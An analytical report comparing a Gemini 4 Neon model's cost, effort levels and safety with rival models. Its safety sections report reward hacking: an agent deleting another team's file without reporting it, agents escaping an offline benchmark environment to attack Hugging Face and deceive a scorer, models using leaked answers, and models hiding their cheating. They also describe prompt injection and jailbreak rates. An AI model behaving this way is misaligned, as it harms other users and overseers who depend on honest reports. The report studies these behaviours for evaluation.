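Neon cost 42% less on the long prompt. Copes was probably comparing it with Opus 5.5, because Carbon's input still cost less than Neon's that week. Neon's input price is only 25% below that of Opus 5.5, so something else must explain the rest of the saving. Google's tokenizer may have split the same prompt into about 23% fewer tokens, or Neon may have written a shorter response.

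However, on one short coding task, writing a program to read a CSV file (a plain-text table), Neon used almost eight times as many thinking tokens as Opus 5.5 and cost three times as much. It also used about four times as many tokens as Opus 5.5 on SimpleBench's 200 questions. On Cursor's long tasks, by contrast, Neon at the high thinking level beat Opus 5.5 at the same cost. These results suggest that Neon is good value for long jobs but poor value for large numbers of short questions, unless the developer lowers the thinking level.

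Four correct answers don't establish that Neon is reliable. A model that failed 53% of such tasks would still get four in a row right about one time in twenty. The thinking-token count is more useful, because one clear case is enough to show that Neon can use more tokens than a simple request needs. Only SimpleBench's larger sample showed that this happens on more than one prompt.

Copes also relays a 32-minute review by a developer known as Theo, who used Neon intensively on real projects in a coding tool called T3 Code. The jobs included finding out why a server was slow, setting up another machine, diagnosing a bug in T3 Code itself, and making a project called TS-Rust smaller and faster. Overall, Copes considers Neon much stronger than its middle position suggests, but also describes where it fell short.

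Work like this tests things that benchmarks usually leave out, such as undocumented setups and instructions that change partway through. But Theo chose the jobs, knew which model was doing them, and didn't run every job on a rival model. The review can show that Neon can make a certain repair and that it sometimes fails, but not how often either happens or whether Carbon would have done better.

Marie Haynes, who works in search engine optimization (helping websites rank higher in search results), avoided one of those weaknesses by judging answers without knowing which model had written them. *I Blind-Tested 3 Gemini Models On Real SEO Questions* (Haynes, 2026) compared Neon, Hydrogen and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash on six questions, and Neon won five.

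If the three models were equally good, Neon would win at least five of six only about 2% of the time, so the result is fair evidence that Haynes prefers Neon's answers on this kind of question. The size of that preference is much less certain, because the result is compatible with a long-run win rate anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. Since the test had one judge and did not include Carbon, it is mainly useful for choosing between Neon and Hydrogen, where its result agrees with those from Cursor and Vals AI.

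The less favorable reports are vaguer. Aleinikov, who ran no tests, writes that developers still prefer Opus 5.5 for ambiguous decisions about how to structure software, and Carbon for the longest research projects. Neon beat Opus 5.5 on Cursor's tasks, which are also ambiguous, but a correctness score may not reflect whether a design will be easy to maintain in a year. These complaints give a team that does a lot of design work a reason to run its own comparison before switching.

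### Whether xhigh is worth its price

Cursor's figures are the most useful here because they cover all four of Neon's levels on the same tasks. If the score is treated as a success rate, the price of each additional success rises steeply.

| Change of level | Points gained | Added cost per task | Cost per extra success |
|---|---|---|---|
| low to medium | 12.2 | $1.81 | about $15 |
| medium to high | 6.0 | $3.47 | about $58 |
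| high to xhigh | 1.7 | $4.13 | about $243 |

The last gain, of 1.7 points, may not be real, since Cursor warns that small differences between scores may not be statistically meaningful. It came with a 63% increase in cost.

Higher effort settings help even less in office automation. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* uses Zapier's private tasks but scores agents on the share of objectives they complete without breaking a rule. Neon scored 79.3% at xhigh and 79.2% at high, while Carbon scored 77.8%. On Zapier's own leaderboard, Neon did best at low in operations, at medium in finance, and at xhigh only in sales and marketing.

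Copes likewise advises leaving Neon on high, which Copes considers almost always better than xhigh. That advice draws partly on Adam Holter's chart of Neon's four levels against their cost, so it is not fully independent of the benchmarks. But the tests cover different work and use different scoring rules, and their results agree with the small gain that Artificial Analysis found on its Intelligence Index.

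For many teams, medium is a more promising alternative to high than xhigh is. Running all of Cursor's tasks at medium and repeating only the failures at high would cost an average of $5.84 per task, 11% less than starting at high. The saving disappears if checking each result costs more than 70 cents.

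## Evidence on safety, honesty and cheating

Neon comes close to Carbon on most tests of ability, but there is much less evidence that it is as safe. Google says Neon keeps Carbon-level protections against severe misuse and prompt injection, and passes 99.2% of an internal evaluation of agent honesty. The security company Gray Swan found that Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs on a separate test, ten times the rate of GPT-6.2 Astra but about an eighth of the rate of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Neither percentage shows how Neon compares with Carbon.

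### Google's claims

Severe misuse means using a model to cause serious harm, for example by developing weapons or attacking computer systems. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the model will follow them instead of the user's. Prompt injection is more dangerous with an agent than with a chatbot, because an agent can send messages, change files or spend money.

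Free Press Journal reports the claim of Carbon-level protection and the 99.2% pass rate without describing either test. To interpret the honesty score, readers would need to know how many tasks Google used, what it counted as dishonest and who or what judged the answers. *Google, Gemini 4 Neon 출시* lists Google's model card and evaluation methods page for Neon among its sources. But because the honesty evaluation is internal, outsiders can't easily repeat it on Neon or run it on a rival model.

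"Carbon-level" is also a relative claim, which would be true if both models' protections failed equally often. To check it, someone would have to try the same attacks on both models and compare the failure rates.

The claim is easier to believe about the separate software that screens a model's inputs and outputs than about the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Google can use the same screening software with Neon as with Carbon. But it adapted Neon from Carbon, and further training can weaken refusals a model has already learned.

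### What Google's safety reports assess

Google publishes the full results of its safety evaluations in separate reports and summarizes them in model cards, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*. The evaluations follow Google's Frontier Safety Framework, last updated in April 2026. The framework sets "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could create a risk of severe harm if Google added no safeguards.

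Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies those thresholds to the first Gemini 4 model. It covers three kinds of misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each, Google describes who might cause harm and how, tests Argon against the threshold, and includes testing by outside organizations. The weapons section also considers whether Argon recognized that it was being tested and did badly on purpose, which would make it look less dangerous than it is.

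Google assesses Argon's safeguards separately, including how well they resist attempts to get around them. The risk is greatest when a model can do serious harm and its safeguards are weak.

The rest of the assessment covers loss of control, where a model acts against its developers' intentions and they can't reliably stop it. Google concludes that Argon does not significantly speed up AI research from start to finish, although it automates some parts of the work. The report also has an assessment of cheating and overreach, the kind of behavior that Gray Swan tests.

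Argon's results don't necessarily apply to Neon. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) describes Carbon as substantially better than Argon at coding and knowledge work. If Argon fell below a threshold, Carbon or Neon might still reach it.

Carbon is a better guide to Neon because the two models are closely related and score about the same on many tests. But Neon has a thinking level that Carbon lacks, and it beats Carbon at some kinds of work. Google could reasonably rely on Carbon's results for dangers where Neon is clearly weaker, but it would need new tests for other dangers.

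Google reported separate cybersecurity and honesty scores for Neon, so it ran some new tests on the model. The fact that Neon came from Carbon doesn't show whether Google repeated the assessments of weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index had no entry for Carbon in early November, when only approved defenders could use the model. Its entry for Argon was dated 13 October, the day Google released that model to developers.

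### Cybersecurity scores with the safety filters off

Neon scored 48.3% on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitGym, compared with 54.8% for Carbon. On CWE-Bench v2, Neon scored 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75.0%. *Google, Gemini 4 Neon 출시* reports that Google measured its cybersecurity scores with safety filters off.

The scores therefore measure what Neon can do, not what it will do for an ordinary customer. A higher score means Neon is more useful to a company looking for weaknesses in its own systems, but also more dangerous if an attacker gets around the filters.

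Neon's 6.5-point deficit on ExploitGym is larger than its deficit on any of the eight tests in the Vals Index, so "near Carbon" is a less accurate description here than for most office work or coding. The gap is mildly reassuring about misuse, because Neon seems less capable of causing this kind of harm than a model Google had already released. But Neon is also faster and usually cheaper, so an attacker could make more attempts with it.

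### Neon for cyber and the Fairwind Program

Google's Fairwind Program gives selected cybersecurity defenders access to models, or versions of models, that Google isn't ready to offer everyone. The Argon report lists the program under "trusted access", alongside Google's other safeguards. A hospital checking its own network and someone trying to break into it can make the same request, and a model often can't distinguish between them. Vetting customers beforehand lets Google offer the hospital more help.

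Franzen reports that Google planned to use Carbon's head start in the program to collect feedback and improve the model's guardrails. Google released ordinary Neon without that step and restricted only Neon for cyber to the program.

Google may have skipped the waiting period because Carbon had been available to the public for eight days and was stronger on ExploitGym. Attackers could already use Carbon, so holding back ordinary Neon would have denied them little. Google could also reuse whatever it had learned about Carbon's guardrails.

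Free Press Journal reports Google's claim that Neon for cyber achieved record scores on several cybersecurity benchmarks. The scores above don't support it, since Neon trailed Carbon on one test and Fable 5.2 on the other. The records must come from other benchmarks, or from a special version that scores higher than the Neon tested above.

The program's safety depends on how well Google vets members and how well they protect their accounts. A stolen account would give an attacker the same help a legitimate defender gets. Ordinary customers can't use Neon for cyber, so they shouldn't expect the results Google advertises for it.

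### Outside tests of misuse and prompt injection

Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety tests, on 1 December 2026. The company writes the tests and keeps the questions private. Two of the tests measure how often people bypass a model's safeguards to get help with chemical or biological weapons.

Neon's safeguards failed in 5.7% of single attempts on the chemical weapons test and 6.2% on the biological weapons test. GPT-6.2 Astra's failed in 1.4% and 2.9%, and those of the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol failed in 2.3% and 3.3%. Neon's failure rate was therefore about four times Astra's on the chemical test and about twice Astra's on the biological one.

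Building a weapon also takes materials, skill and equipment, so a failure on this test doesn't mean that someone could build one. But a 5.7% failure rate offers less protection than it may suggest, because a determined person can try again. If each attempt independently had a 5.7% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 44% chance of succeeding at least once. Against Astra, the chance would be 13%. Real attempts aren't independent, so these numbers only illustrate how a small difference can grow. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan found safeguards weakening under sustained pressure.

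These results make Neon look weaker than OpenAI's newest models, but they don't contradict Google, which claimed only that Neon matches Carbon. Gray Swan also has a report on Carbon, and comparing Carbon's rates with Neon's would be the most direct outside check of that claim.

The evidence on prompt injection is more favorable. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test. At the other extreme, attackers succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, apparently with 15 attempts. Faisal doesn't say which Gemini models did well, so Neon's result could be better or worse than this suggests.

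Even a strong result leaves some risk. Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes a contest, reported in March, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 prompt-injection attacks on 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each. The contest predates Neon, but a company that lets an agent read outside email should still require a person to approve payments and other actions that are hard to undo.

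### How often Neon cheats

Gray Swan's cheating test measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to appear successful without properly doing the job. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) explains that developers often train models by rewarding them for results. A model can then learn to produce whatever earns the reward, even if that isn't what the developer wanted.

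Gray Swan counts three kinds of behavior as cheating: tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Faisal gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several software teams share. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

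The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan runs each version of a scenario five times. The main score is the percentage of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
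| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. Gray Swan's range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. If Neon's results vary similarly, its range would be roughly 3.5% to 12.5%. The gap between Neon and the two Claude models could then be due to chance, while its gaps with Astra and Hydrogen are probably real. Neon's improvement over Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be due to chance.

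Carbon's cheating rate is less clear. Gray Swan's front page lists a report on Carbon but doesn't show its cheating score, and Faisal says only that the Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. Neon scored 8.0%, so if Gray Swan included Carbon in this test, Carbon cheated at least as often as Neon. Hydrogen scored 18.6%, so the 19.5% must be Carbon's or Argon's.

Gray Swan has commercial ties to some of the companies it ranks. It pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers. Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models took the seven best places in the cheating ranking, among the users of its platform. These ties call for some caution, but Google's models did well on prompt injection, and Gray Swan publishes its data for others to examine.

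The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, presents cheating on small office jobs as a warning about work where more is at stake. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. That finding makes Neon's 8.0% rate relevant beyond Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, although the research does not show how much serious misbehavior to expect from a model with that rate.

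In July, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, escaped from an environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. OpenAI's newest models have the lowest cheating rates in the table, so a company's record can change quickly between models.

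### The honesty score and the cheating rate

Neon failed 0.8% of Google's honesty evaluation but cheated in 8.0% of Gray Swan's runs. Both figures can be correct because an agent can cheat without lying, for example by deleting another team's file and reporting exactly what it did. It can also lie without cheating on the task itself, for example by doing the work properly and then claiming to have run a test it skipped.

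If both tests used the same tasks and Google counted every instance of concealed cheating as dishonest, Neon could conceal its cheating in at most 0.8% of all runs. It would then have to admit to at least nine out of ten cases, which would be unusually candid. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

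Those tests took place before Neon's release, and Neon may be more honest. But it is at least as likely that agents have fewer opportunities to cheat in Google's evaluation, or that it checks only whether their final reports are true. A more demanding test would be to take the runs in which Neon cheated, ask it what it had done and count the false answers. Few false answers would be much stronger evidence of honesty than a score of 99.2% on a mix of tasks in which Neon may rarely have had anything to hide.

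Zapier's office tasks offer another way to check the claim. The best Neon run failed about 44% of them. If Neon made a false report in only 0.8% of runs, it would be claiming success in fewer than 2% of its failures, compared with 91% for Gemini in Zapier's earlier analysis. Zapier could test whether the improvement is that large by repeating the analysis.

Honesty also differs from accuracy. A model that sincerely reports a wrong figure could pass an honesty test and still mislead a person who relies on the figure. Franzen reports that Carbon had a higher hallucination rate than Argon on a test of factual knowledge, meaning it more often gave false answers with confidence. Neon may have inherited this weakness.

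### How cheating distorts the cost of a successful task

Cheating can make a model look cheaper than it is. If a benchmark counts a cheated task as a pass, the buyer pays for a success that never happened. The corrected cost is:

cost per real success = cost per attempt ÷ (pass rate − share of runs that pass by cheating)

Artificial Analysis measured costs of $6.44 a task for Neon at xhigh and $7.76 for Carbon at high. The table uses these costs with several possible cheating rates and assumes, for illustration only, that each model appears to pass 60% of its tasks.

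| Runs that pass by cheating | Neon, cost per real success | Carbon, cost per real success | Neon's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for either model | $10.73 | $12.93 | 17% |
| Neon 8%, Carbon none | $12.38 | $12.93 | 4% |
| 8% for both | $12.38 | $14.92 | 17% |
| Neon 8%, Carbon 19.5% | $12.38 | $19.16 | 35% |

If both models cheat equally often, both cost more but the percentage saving stays the same. The saving changes only if one model cheats more than the other, so Carbon's missing cheating rate affects the cost claim as well as the safety claim. The saving at Neon's high level is more secure because Neon cost less than half as much as Carbon there. Under the same assumptions, Neon would still save at least 42% if it cheated in 8% of runs and Carbon never did.

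These examples probably overstate how much cheating raises scores on well-run benchmarks. Some testers look for cheating and remove it, as in the corrected Terminal-Bench 4.1 scores in Google's launch table. Gray Swan's rates come from its own scenarios, and a model may cheat more or less often elsewhere. Some of the behavior Gray Swan counts, such as crossing a boundary, wouldn't necessarily raise a benchmark score.

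Other tests, however, show that the distortion can be large. NIST, the US standards agency, says the testing company Scale AI caught models searching the internet for a benchmark's answers. When Scale AI blocked access to the site that hosted many of them, performance fell by about 15%. If 15% of the apparent successes disappeared and the total bill stayed the same, each remaining success would cost about 18% more.

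CAISI, NIST's AI center, searched its records of agent tests for similar behavior. *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* reports that some agents had obtained leaked solutions and some had exploited the grading. A cost comparison based only on final scores would have counted those runs as legitimate successes.

Cheating can also lower the measured cost of an attempt, because looking up an answer usually takes fewer tokens than working it out. The token bill doesn't include any damage a shortcut causes. In Gray Swan's build-cache example, the agent that deleted the file might have looked quick and cheap on a usage report, but the other team spent hours rebuilding it.
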